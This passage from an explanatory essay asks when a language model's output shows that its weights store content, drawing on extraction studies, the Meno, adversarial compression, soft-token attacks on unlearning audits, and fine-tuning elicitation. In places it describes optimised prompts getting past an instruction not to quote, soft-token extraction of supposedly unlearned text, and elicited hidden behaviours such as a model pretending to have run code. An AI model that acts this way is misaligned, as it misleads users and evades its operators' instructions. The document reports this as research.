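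When a product's workings are hidden, a control text can help show whether it is looking text up. A system that looks books up should do about as well on a novel from last month as on one from 1997, provided that both are equally easy to find online. The weights can hold only the older one. If the system recites both, its success with the older book is poor evidence about its weights. If it recites only the older one, retrieval is a much less plausible explanation. Equal availability matters because pirated copies of a famous old novel are probably easier to find than copies of a new one.

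### Completions that survived deletion

Extracting a passage from a model does not prove that the model was trained on it. The main evidence is a retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, who deleted sequences from the training data and found that new models still completed about 40% of them. The data was 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, and each sequence was the first 50 tokens of a document. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, they deleted 151,598 sequences.

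Liu and colleagues repeated the retraining with stricter filters, which also deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. These are the results for the same model size:

| What the filter deleted | Training data lost | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the sequence | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
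| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

With exact deletion, the share was also about 40% for bigger models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

Many of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates. One was the beginning of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter had removed the exact 50-token sequence, but the amendment remained elsewhere with different punctuation or a few words left out. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of a small random sample of the surviving completions and found some for every one. The forward argument holds up well in cases like this. The amendment's wording is in the weights, and the model learned it from other copies.

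Templates are less straightforward. A genealogy website has pages for many surnames, each with the same questions about where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. A model retrained without the Ragsdale page can still complete it, because it has learned the template from the other pages and can copy "Ragsdale" from the prompt. The weights therefore store most of the passage without necessarily storing anything about the Ragsdales.

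The strictest filter left mostly patterns, such as the ten times table, the alphabet and lists of consecutive dates. Premise 4 fails for these patterns, at least for a particular table or list, because the model can produce the continuation from a general rule.

The 40% is probably higher than it would be for passages from novels, because the targets were only 25 tokens long, half the length that Cooper and colleagues used, and all came from the openings of web pages, which are full of menus, titles and standard phrases. The study also reports no case of what it calls "creative generalization", where a model produces the right text without either closely similar text in the training data or a recognisable pattern to continue. Such a case would be a serious problem for the forward argument, because it would mean that a long, distinctive passage could come out of weights that had never stored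 it. However, the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that much more capable models never produce text this way.

Cooper and colleagues object that a near-duplicate of a training passage is, for practical purposes, training data. On their view, the model that completes the Sixth Amendment has memorised it and is not a counterexample. They also take Liu and colleagues to be claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, but that reading seems too strong. Liu and colleagues describe the surviving texts as near-duplicates, partial copies or predictable text, and report a high overlap between the texts models complete and their training data. They object to defining "in the training data" by matching runs of tokens. The two groups largely agree about why the completions happen, but differ over what to call the surviving copies.

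### The text and the document

Output that is strong evidence that a text is in the weights can still be weak evidence that a particular document was in the training data, because the model may have learned the text from a quotation elsewhere. Someone who tested Phi 4 only on the page of Coates's book that quotes Obama might conclude that Microsoft had trained it on the book. Someone could make the same mistake with *Beloved*. The seven largest models in the study by Cooper and colleagues had all memorised the same two passages of the novel, both of which are widely quoted online.

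In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in every copy with random ones, in different places each time, so no copy contained the original text or even a long run of it. After training on the copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word. The training data carried the information, spread over many documents, but searching the data for the original text would have found nothing.

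A model that recites all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* in order has almost certainly trained on the full text in some form, because scattered quotations are unlikely to add up to a whole novel. But reciting a book doesn't necessarily show which copy the model learned from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, whose file of *1984* includes an editor's foreword and an appendix. The test extracted the novel from the model, but not the foreword or the appendix. The most likely explanation is that the novel also appeared in many other places in the training data, while the foreword did not. Extracting the foreword would therefore be better evidence that a model had trained on that particular file than extracting the novel.

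## When the prompt supplies the content

In the extraction experiments, the prompts were too short or too ordinary to contain the text that came out. Other prompts may well contain it, and then the premise most in doubt is premise 3 of the forward argument, that the procedure did not supply the output. The same problem arises in the *Meno*, a dialogue that Plato wrote in about 385 BCE. Socrates gets a piece of geometry out of an untaught slave boy by asking questions, and concludes that the boy had it in him all along. Vlastos (1965) remarked in *Anamnesis in the Meno* that the scene offers a chance, rare in Greek philosophy, to compare a theory with the data behind it. Plato gives the whole conversation, so readers can check what Socrates contributed and what the boy did.

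### The geometry lesson in the *Meno*

Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. In the translation on MIT OpenCourseWare, the boy first answers that they would be twice as long. Socrates shows him that four-foot sides give 16 square feet, not eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and after that he admits that he doesn't know. (The right answer is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, so no whole number would have worked.)

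Up to this point, the main questions have been open, and the boy has answered them incorrectly. Socrates then adds three more squares to make a large square of 16 square feet, and he himself draws a diagonal across each of the four smaller squares. The diagonals enclose a tilted square. The boy counts four half-squares inside it and two in the original square, agrees that four is double two, and points to the diagonal as the line they were looking for.

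Socrates had promised "nothing but questioning", and Meno, the boy's owner, confirms that nobody ever taught him geometry. Socrates concludes that the true opinions were already inside the boy, who must have learned them before he was born. This is the same reasoning as the forward argument, except that the opinions are stored in a soul rather than in a network's weights.

The obvious objection is that Socrates' questions contained the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008), philosophers have never treated the scene as a significant defence of innate knowledge, because it is too easy to suspect that Socrates gave the solution away. Socrates himself drew the diagonal, which is the solution. Of the boy's 18 replies in this last stage, 11 simply agree with Socrates. His agreement is weak evidence that he knew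 the answer, since he had earlier agreed, wrongly and more than once, that doubling the sides gives a square of eight square feet.

Haslanger's lecture notes, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, give the standard reply that Socrates offered options, but the boy judged for himself whether each step was correct. The dialogue offers some support for this. When Socrates asks whether four times as large is double, the boy answers "No, by Zeus", which contradicts his first answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* accepts much of both views: Socrates asks leading questions and eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but the boy still works out how it follows from things he already believed.

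The objection and the reply are compatible because they concern different content. The boy contributed counting, simple arithmetic and the ability to see that a step follows, while Socrates contributed the diagonal. Haslanger also raises the possibility, which Socrates ignores, that the boy acquired the knowledge by reasoning during the conversation. The lesson is therefore good evidence that the boy could follow a short proof, but almost no evidence that he already had the theorem.

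### Counting what a prompt can carry

With a language model, we can measure how much of an output's content comes from the prompt and how much from the model. We count an output as evidence of storage only to the extent that it contains more information than the prompt that produced it.

The rule rests on a counting argument. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens, so they can produce at most $V^k$ different passages. But there are $V^n$ possible passages of $n$ tokens. If someone picks one of these at random, without regard to the weights, then

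$$P(\text{some } k\text{-token prompt produces it}) \le \frac{V^k}{V^n} = V^{-(n-k)}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that some prompt one token shorter than the passage will elicit it is at most 1 in 50,000. For prompts ten tokens shorter, the chance is about 1 in $10^{47}$. If a much shorter prompt does elicit the passage, the weights almost certainly hold information about it, but success with a prompt as long as the passage doesn't show this.

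Real passages are not random, so a model that knows English may need only about 200 bits to specify a 50-token sentence it has never seen, as in the earlier example of arithmetic coding. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits, so a 12-token prompt could, in principle, encode the whole sentence. The rule should therefore count only the information in the output that general knowledge of the language doesn't explain. Morris and colleagues used their reference model to make the same kind of subtraction.

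Judging an extraction requires estimating how much information the prompt carries about the target. An ordinary prefix from a novel carries little, as the models that failed with the same prefixes show. Subtracting the prompt's length from the target's would therefore be too crude. In the 50-token test, where the two are equally long, it would give a successful extraction no credit. An optimised prompt may carry much more information, because the search chose every part of it for its effect on the target, and the safe assumption is that all of its capacity might be in use. Choosing the best of 1,000 ready-made prompts adds much less, at most about 10 bits.

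### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a measurement. For a model $M$ and a passage $y$, let $x^*$ be the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly $y$ under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is the length of the passage divided by the length of that prompt, both in tokens:

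$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training passage as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above some threshold, which they set at 1 in their experiments. Suppose a sentence has 24 tokens. If the shortest prompt has four tokens, the ratio is 6, and most of the sentence must have come from the weights. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8, and the prompt could have contained the entire sentence.

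There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so an automatic search looks for the shortest one that makes the model output the passage. It starts from five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the passage more likely. It then tries again with one token fewer after a success, or five more after a failure. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio of passage length to prompt length can be higher than the measured one.

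In one example, they asked Llama 2 7B for a famous quote and let the search add two tokens, "Iron imper". The model replied with a 16-word saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The second token is clearly a hint about which saying is wanted. But two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry only about 30 bits, which is enough to pick one saying out of a billion if the sayings are already in the weights, but not nearly enough to spell one out. When they added a hidden instruction not to give famous quotes, this prompt stopped working, but the search found another short one that worked. A test of storage should still find the saying in this case, because the instruction didn't change the weights.

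Schwarzschild and colleagues then checked the method on text that a model can't have memorised. With Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, 47% of 100 famous quotes had a ratio above 1. None of 100 random token strings did, and neither did any sentence from news articles that appeared after the model's training. The news sentences are the better control, because English is predictable enough that the model might have compressed them without having seen them. The random strings tell us little, since by the counting argument the chance of even one success was only about 0.2%.

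Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotes, and 11% of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1, compared with 47% of the original quotes. They take the drop as a sign that the test detects exact wording, which seems right. But the 11% are false positives unless those paraphrases also appeared in the training data or stayed very close to quotes that did.

A higher threshold would presumably remove some of them, but no choice is obviously correct. A threshold of 1 is simple but ignores how predictable the passage is. The threshold could instead be the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer passages then count as memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues also mention arithmetic coding with a language model that was never trained on the passage. This is closest to the accounting rule, but it requires a suitable control model.

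Even a good threshold won't settle every case. A chat model can count from 1 to 1,000 when told to, which gives an enormous ratio of output length to prompt length. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such prompts as a grey area outside the scope of their work, which is mainly about creative writing. A model that counts from 1,001 to 2,000 just as easily has, like the pocket calculator, stored a method rather than the list from 1 to 1,000.

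### Soft tokens

The compression ratio counts tokens, which is reasonable only if every token can carry a similar, small amount of information. Soft tokens can carry far more. Researchers had used them to extract supposedly unlearned text from models, and took their success as evidence that unlearning had failed. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested whether that inference was valid (*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

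They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they compared the original model, a version trained on TOFU, and versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. They added soft tokens after each question and tuned them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the TOFU answer. If this failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The table shows the average number of soft tokens needed.

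| Version of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The numbers varied a lot from question to question, but none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. Llama 2 is the cleaner control because it came out before TOFU, so its training data can't have included the answers. They were just as easy to get out of Llama 2 as out of a model trained on them.

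The trained versions very probably stored many of the answers, and the unlearned versions may have too, so the unlearning may not have worked. But a procedure that succeeds equally often whether or not a model stores the answers can't show which is true.

Chen and colleagues ran the same attack on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The attack needed an average of about 4 to 6.5 soft tokens, depending on the prompt format, compared with 5.6 for Llama 3. This is weaker evidence than the TOFU result, because Llama 3 was surely trained on text about Harry Potter and so isn't a control that lacks the content.

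They also tried to elicit strings of random characters, which were almost certainly not in any training data. Here the prompt consisted only of soft tokens. One was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Some attempts got stuck and had to start again, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Chen and colleagues drew each character at random from 94 symbols, so a string of 150 holds

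$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}.$$

A soft token for these models is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can carry

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits},$$

enough for about 66 such strings. An ordinary Llama 2 token carries about 15 bits, so a soft token has over 4,000 times the capacity. If someone computed a compression ratio by counting a soft token as one token, random noise would look thoroughly memorised.

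Capacity alone doesn't explain how the text gets into the soft token. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack is an extreme form of prompt tuning, a method that adapts a model to a task by training a soft prompt instead of the weights. In the attack, the training set is a single answer, and every step adjusts the soft tokens to make that answer more likely. The attacker therefore has to know the answer beforehand. The procedure amounts to training on the answer and keeping the result in the prompt. (Training that changes the weights can supply content in much the same way.)

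The tuned tokens might still differ between models that already had the content and models that didn't. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens tuned for the original models from those tuned for the trained versions. It worked on its training examples, but they couldn't get one that worked reliably on the unlearned models.

### Prompting a network with random weights

Soft prompts can work even on a transformer that has learned nothing, so Llama's training need not be why soft tokens work so well on it. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) studied a transformer with entirely random weights and a single attention layer, the component that combines information from different parts of the input. They proved that for almost every such set of weights, and for any function in a broad class, some soft prompt makes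 the network approximate that function.

The class consists of Hölder functions, which have no sudden jumps. Moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $L d^\alpha$, where $L$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $0 < \alpha \le 1$. The inputs must come from a bounded, smooth shape, such as the surface of a sphere.

Hsu and Lai construct the prompt explicitly:

1. Take $n$ sample points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the function's value at each, $y_1, \dots, y_n$.
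2. A standard way to estimate the function at a new point $x$ is to average the sample values, giving nearby points more weight. The constant $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

3. An attention layer also computes a weighted average, with weights that are exponentials. For each sample, solve a small set of linear equations to find a soft token that receives the weight $w_i(x)$ and contributes the value $y_i$. With random weights, these equations almost always have a solution.
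4. Put the $n$ soft tokens in front of the query $x$.

The prompt lists the target function's values one by one, and the network only averages them, so accuracy depends on the length of the prompt. For a smooth function on a sphere, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, so halving the error takes about four times as many tokens. In numerical tests on a sphere, the network was almost exactly as accurate as calculating the average directly.

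Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem means that the existence of a working prompt doesn't show that the weights store the output. Hsu and Lai's result goes further in one respect, because the same prompt works for every query, including those that weren't among the samples. The ability comes from the prompt, so correct answers to new questions aren't good evidence here that the model has the ability, though they usually are.

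The theorem applies to Hsu and Lai's network, which is far simpler than a language model and works with numbers rather than text. The prompt may also need many tokens with large values. The proof gives no reason to think that an untrained network would answer a short question in English, so a network's answer may still be evidence of what it stores if the prompt's content is restricted.

### Two tests for a successful prompt

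An output is still good evidence that a model stores the content if the procedure that elicited it can be run without knowing the answer and fails on a control model that never had the content.

Someone who doesn't know the answer can't deliberately put it in the prompt. The soft-token attack clearly fails this test. Socrates seems to fail it too, since he knew which line to draw. According to Haslanger's notes, though, two people who didn't know the solution could have had a similar conversation. That conversation could pass the test, but one of the two would have had to think of the diagonal.

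One of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments does pass. They optimised prompts only to make Llama 2 respond affirmatively, without using any information about the true answers. With these prompts, Llama 2 correctly answered 57% of a set of Harry Potter questions, and a version trained to forget the books correctly answered 50%. The prompts can't have contained the answers, though the model may have guessed or inferred some of them.

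The test also has to cover the scoring. Suppose a tester who doesn't know someone's birth year collects 1,000 different replies, and a colleague who knows it picks out the right one. The colleague's choice supplies up to 10 bits of information, which is more than enough to identify a year.

The control model guards against guessing and inference as well as help from the prompt. The best control is usually the same model before it was trained on the content, because a weaker model might fail for unrelated reasons. Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure on the control, including any optimisation. A search fits its prompt to one set of weights, so the finished prompt may fail on another model even if that model stores the same content. If Chen and colleagues had only copied their soft tokens from the trained model to the original, they might well have seen a failure and drawn the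 wrong conclusion.

Socrates could not have used a control, because on his theory every soul has already learned everything, so no one exists who should fail to answer the questions. Researchers sometimes face a milder version of this problem. They may have no comparable model that lacks a famous text, and outsiders can rarely get earlier versions of a commercial model. They then have to rely more on short prompts written by someone who doesn't know the answer, or on matched content that the model can't have seen, such as the 2025 novels in the extraction experiments.

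## When fine-tuning supplies the content

Suppose a model fails a set of chemistry problems. A researcher fine-tunes it on 200 solved examples, and it then solves new problems of the same kind. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had (elicitation) or given it a new one (teaching). Success on new problems shows that the model didn't just memorise the answers, but the examples may still have taught it the method. Soft tokens raise the same problem, but it is worse with fine-tuning because weights can store far more new information than a prompt can.

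We usually judge whether a person already knew something by how much teaching they needed. Someone who speaks fluent Portuguese after hearing five sentences of it must have known the language already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a measurement in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They point out that whether fine-tuning teaches an ability or brings out an existing one matters for safety, because an ability the model already has may take so little data to bring out that people with few resources could do it.

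### Excess description length

As in arithmetic coding, a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a yes-or-no label costs 1 bit if the model is guessing and almost nothing if the model is confident and right. To calculate the excess description length of a training run:

1. Before training on an example, record how many bits its label costs the model as it stands.
2. Train the model on that example and move on to the next.
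3. Add up the costs of all $n$ labels.
4. After training, measure the average cost of a label on new examples of the same kind.
5. Subtract $n$ times this average from the total.

In symbols, with $p_{i-1}$ for the model's probabilities after training on the first $i-1$ examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average cost at the end:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

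Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice sends Bob the labels in compressed form, and both train their copies on each label as it arrives. The sum is the number of bits Alice sends. The subtracted term is the number of bits she would need to send the same number of new labels after training. The difference is the information that went into the model and now helps it predict.

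Take two models that each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. One model guesses on the first five labels and then drops straight to its final cost:

$$(5 \times 1 + 995 \times 0.1) - 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4.5 \text{ bits}$$

The other improves steadily over the whole run, so its labels cost 0.55 bits on average:

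$$1{,}000 \times 0.55 - 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 450 \text{ bits}$$

Tests before and after training would not distinguish these models. But 4.5 bits is only enough to pick one of about 23 alternatives, so it is hard to see how the training could have taught a complicated skill. The first model probably had the ability already, and the second probably learned most of it during training. Even 450 bits is only 56 bytes, though, so there is no fixed boundary between the two cases, and the measure is most useful for comparisons.

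The way the total grows with the training set also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. The average information absorbed per example falls from the start in elicitation, because later examples add little, but it can rise at first in teaching. Suppose a task has 100 separate components and each example shows one of them at random. It takes about 520 examples on average to cover every component. Until then the model can't do the whole task, and each new example may help more than the one before.

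### Random labels, formats and lucky choices

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models, which are simplified mathematical cases rather than experiments. In one, the labels are random. Each yes-or-no label takes about 1 bit to encode during training, and so does each new label afterwards, so the excess description length is about zero, even if the model memorises every training label. The measure therefore counts only what generalises. If someone fine-tuned a model on a list of random phone numbers, the weights would store the numbers, but the excess description length would be close to zero. The measure can help to show whether an ability was present before training, but not whether a particular passage or phone number was.

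Another toy model concerns format. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", a model that initially gives that phrase a low probability will have a high loss on the first few examples, then quickly learn the phrase. The total loss drops early, as in elicitation, even if the model can't yet produce the correct answers. It may then learn the actual task slowly over many more examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

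A single example can also be enough to unlock an ability. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of reply the user wants, and a model that can do arithmetic then gets thousands of other sums right. But if fine-tuning supplied only a few bits, that shows the model was close to having the ability before fine-tuning, not necessarily that it had it. A model that can translate into French and can reverse a string may need only one example to learn to combine the two and produce reversed French, which it may never have done before.

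The measure has other limits. It depends on how the researcher trains the model, so comparisons need the same training method. It gives little weight to rare cases, because a rule that matters for 1% of inputs adds only about 1% as much as one that always matters. The current theory covers only training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

The best check is to use a model whose history is known. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, teaching a model to multiply beforehand turned a later task from teaching into elicitation, and cut the information needed to between a tenth and a hundredth. (Other researchers plant an ability, hide it and then try to unlock it by fine-tuning.)

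### How little training is enough

Researchers can also limit how much fine-tuning can supply by training only a few parameters. In an earlier study led by Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

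*Bits That Count*, a follow-up presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, limits the data instead. On tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning, it reports that a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

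The most extreme result so far is probably from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The 13 numbers adjust the strength of patterns built from the model's own weights, so most of the update's structure comes from the model. Their explanation is that the model already stored the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

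This seems right about the knowledge, since 26 bytes are too few to hold school mathematics. But some of the rise from 76% may reflect only the way the model presented its answers, because the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another test set-up in the same paper. Harder tests give better evidence. Averaged over six maths tests, the same model went from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well.

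The effect of fine-tuning also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same method improved the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions only slightly or made them worse. If the 29 solutions contained everything needed, the smaller models should have benefited more. The comparison doesn't fully rule out teaching, though, because a larger model may learn more from each example.

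A small update that brings out a behaviour is stronger evidence that the model already stored it when researchers know what an update of that size can't teach. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used controls to find a suitable size. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of pretending to have run computer code, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered the first behaviour but none that triggered the other two. When they allowed 5% of the parameters in an adapter (a small set of added weights) to change, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for pretending to run code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

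The result depends on how many parameters are trained. With too few, the model learned nothing, and with all of them it could learn the unfamiliar behaviours as well. Developers also train models not to insult people or recommend drugs, which might make those behaviours harder to learn and distort the comparison. Kane and colleagues' test on Google's Gemma 3 27B avoids this problem. Gemma learned to express distress, which it was already known to do in long conversations, with fewer trainable parameters than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. The behaviours tested are tendencies rather than abilities, and nobody has established how often the method gives a wrong result.

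### Task complexity

The experiments so far limit different things: trained parameters, examples or bits in labels. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to make a model do a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the task complexity is

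$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{program } P \text{, given } \theta \text{, scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T \,\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter's weights, all compressed. The model's weights don't count toward its length. Subtracting its length from that of the shortest program that doesn't use the model, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, would give the amount of information the model contains about the task. This is close to the compression sense of "stored", applied to an ability instead of a text. But no method can calculate the shortest program in general, so researchers find the shortest one they can and treat its length as an upper bound on the minimum.

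Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this for models that had finished the first stage of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. All the models they tested had initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Such a large gain from such a small program is strong evidence that pre-training had supplied most of what the task required.

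Reaching the best score sometimes took much longer programs. Olmo3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for its best result on GSM8K, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions and solve problems, Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the amount needed for high performance at under a kilobyte. (The curves for individual models level off at about 1.25 kilobytes.)

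The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably a large overestimate, because the study's largest training set takes up only about 4 megabytes and a program could in principle include that data and repeat the training. A 6.2-gigabyte program also has room for a complete replacement set of SmolLM3's weights, so its success alone reveals little about the original weights. Since a long program may mean only that nobody has found a short one, it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a short program is that the model already has it.

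The comparison between the stages also has a problem, because developers had included the training data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test in both models' post-training. Post-training may have taught some of the ability that a kilobyte of adaptation then brought out. A short program shows that the ability was in the weights just before the adaptation, but not which earlier stage put it there.

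A more useful control is the same network before any training. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same methods to adapt Olmo3 7B from random weights, the best result on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pre-trained weights. The adaptation therefore could not have supplied the whole ability.

### Training only the two ends of a random network

For simpler tasks, random weights are sometimes enough. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) built small transformers with two layers of random weights and trained only the input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final list into a prediction. The table shows accuracy on new problems. Width is the number of values in each list. The last column is for an LSTM, an older type of network, with all its weights trained.

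| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding the value next to a given marker in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 53.0% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas consider whether the transformer architecture makes such tasks easy to learn or the random weights already implement them in some form. They favour the second explanation because the middle layers never change. If training only the input and output layers is enough, the middle layers must already perform the required computation once the inputs and outputs are suitably encoded. In one of the wide networks, the attention patterns also resembled those that researchers had found in fully trained models.

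It is hard to tell how much the encoding contributes. For addition modulo 199, the two trained layers contain about 400,000 parameters, compared with 13 in the GSM8K experiment. The trained input layer arranged the 199 numbers in circles, which is the structure the task needs because adding angles on a circle works like adding modulo 199. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the input layer or only the output layer, accuracy on new sums was about 1% or less.

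Fine-tuning can supply content the way the markings on a slide rule do. Two blank sticks placed end to end add lengths. Marking both with a logarithmic scale turns that addition into multiplication, because the marks supply the logarithms. The blank sticks were suitable for multiplication, but it would be odd to say they already contained it.

The random layers similarly supplied a general way of combining inputs, and the training supplied the encoding that made it addition. The wide networks succeeded consistently with different random weights, so these particular weights were not specific to addition and would do no better than a control. They would also have been the same if nobody had ever thought of the task, so addition was not "stored" in them in the dependence sense. It seems more accurate to say that wide transformers are easy to teach these tasks than that the ability was in the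 random weights.

Other results show that the random layers contribute little when a task needs specific content. When memorising arbitrary number pairs, a random network with only its input and output layers trained learned about 5% of the associations, while a fully trained network learned 81%. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trained parameters predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

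### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers now largely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, and each right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. In the GSM8K experiment of Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the marks carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Such a small amount of feedback makes it plausible that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the model already has, but it doesn't settle the question, because people can learn new skills by practising with only right-or-wrong marks.

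Much of the dispute concerns a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the main finding on the elicitation side, which Yue and colleagues published in 2025. Reinforcement learning often improved the score on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base model (the model before this training) did as well or better. This suggests that training made the model more reliable at finding solutions it already had, while making some rare ones rarer.

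*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this on individual problems. Reinforcement learning had enabled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong under greedy decoding. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, which is far too high to be luck. This is strong evidence that training elicited an ability the base model already had on these problems, though they are easy.

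On harder tests, the same reasoning needs more care, because pass@k usually counts only the final answer. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. A base model that catches up at large $k$ may therefore have reached some correct answers without a valid solution.

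The opposing view is that unreliable steps can amount to a missing ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$. They count a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, which they infer when 128 attempts all fail. By this definition, the training creates a new ability.

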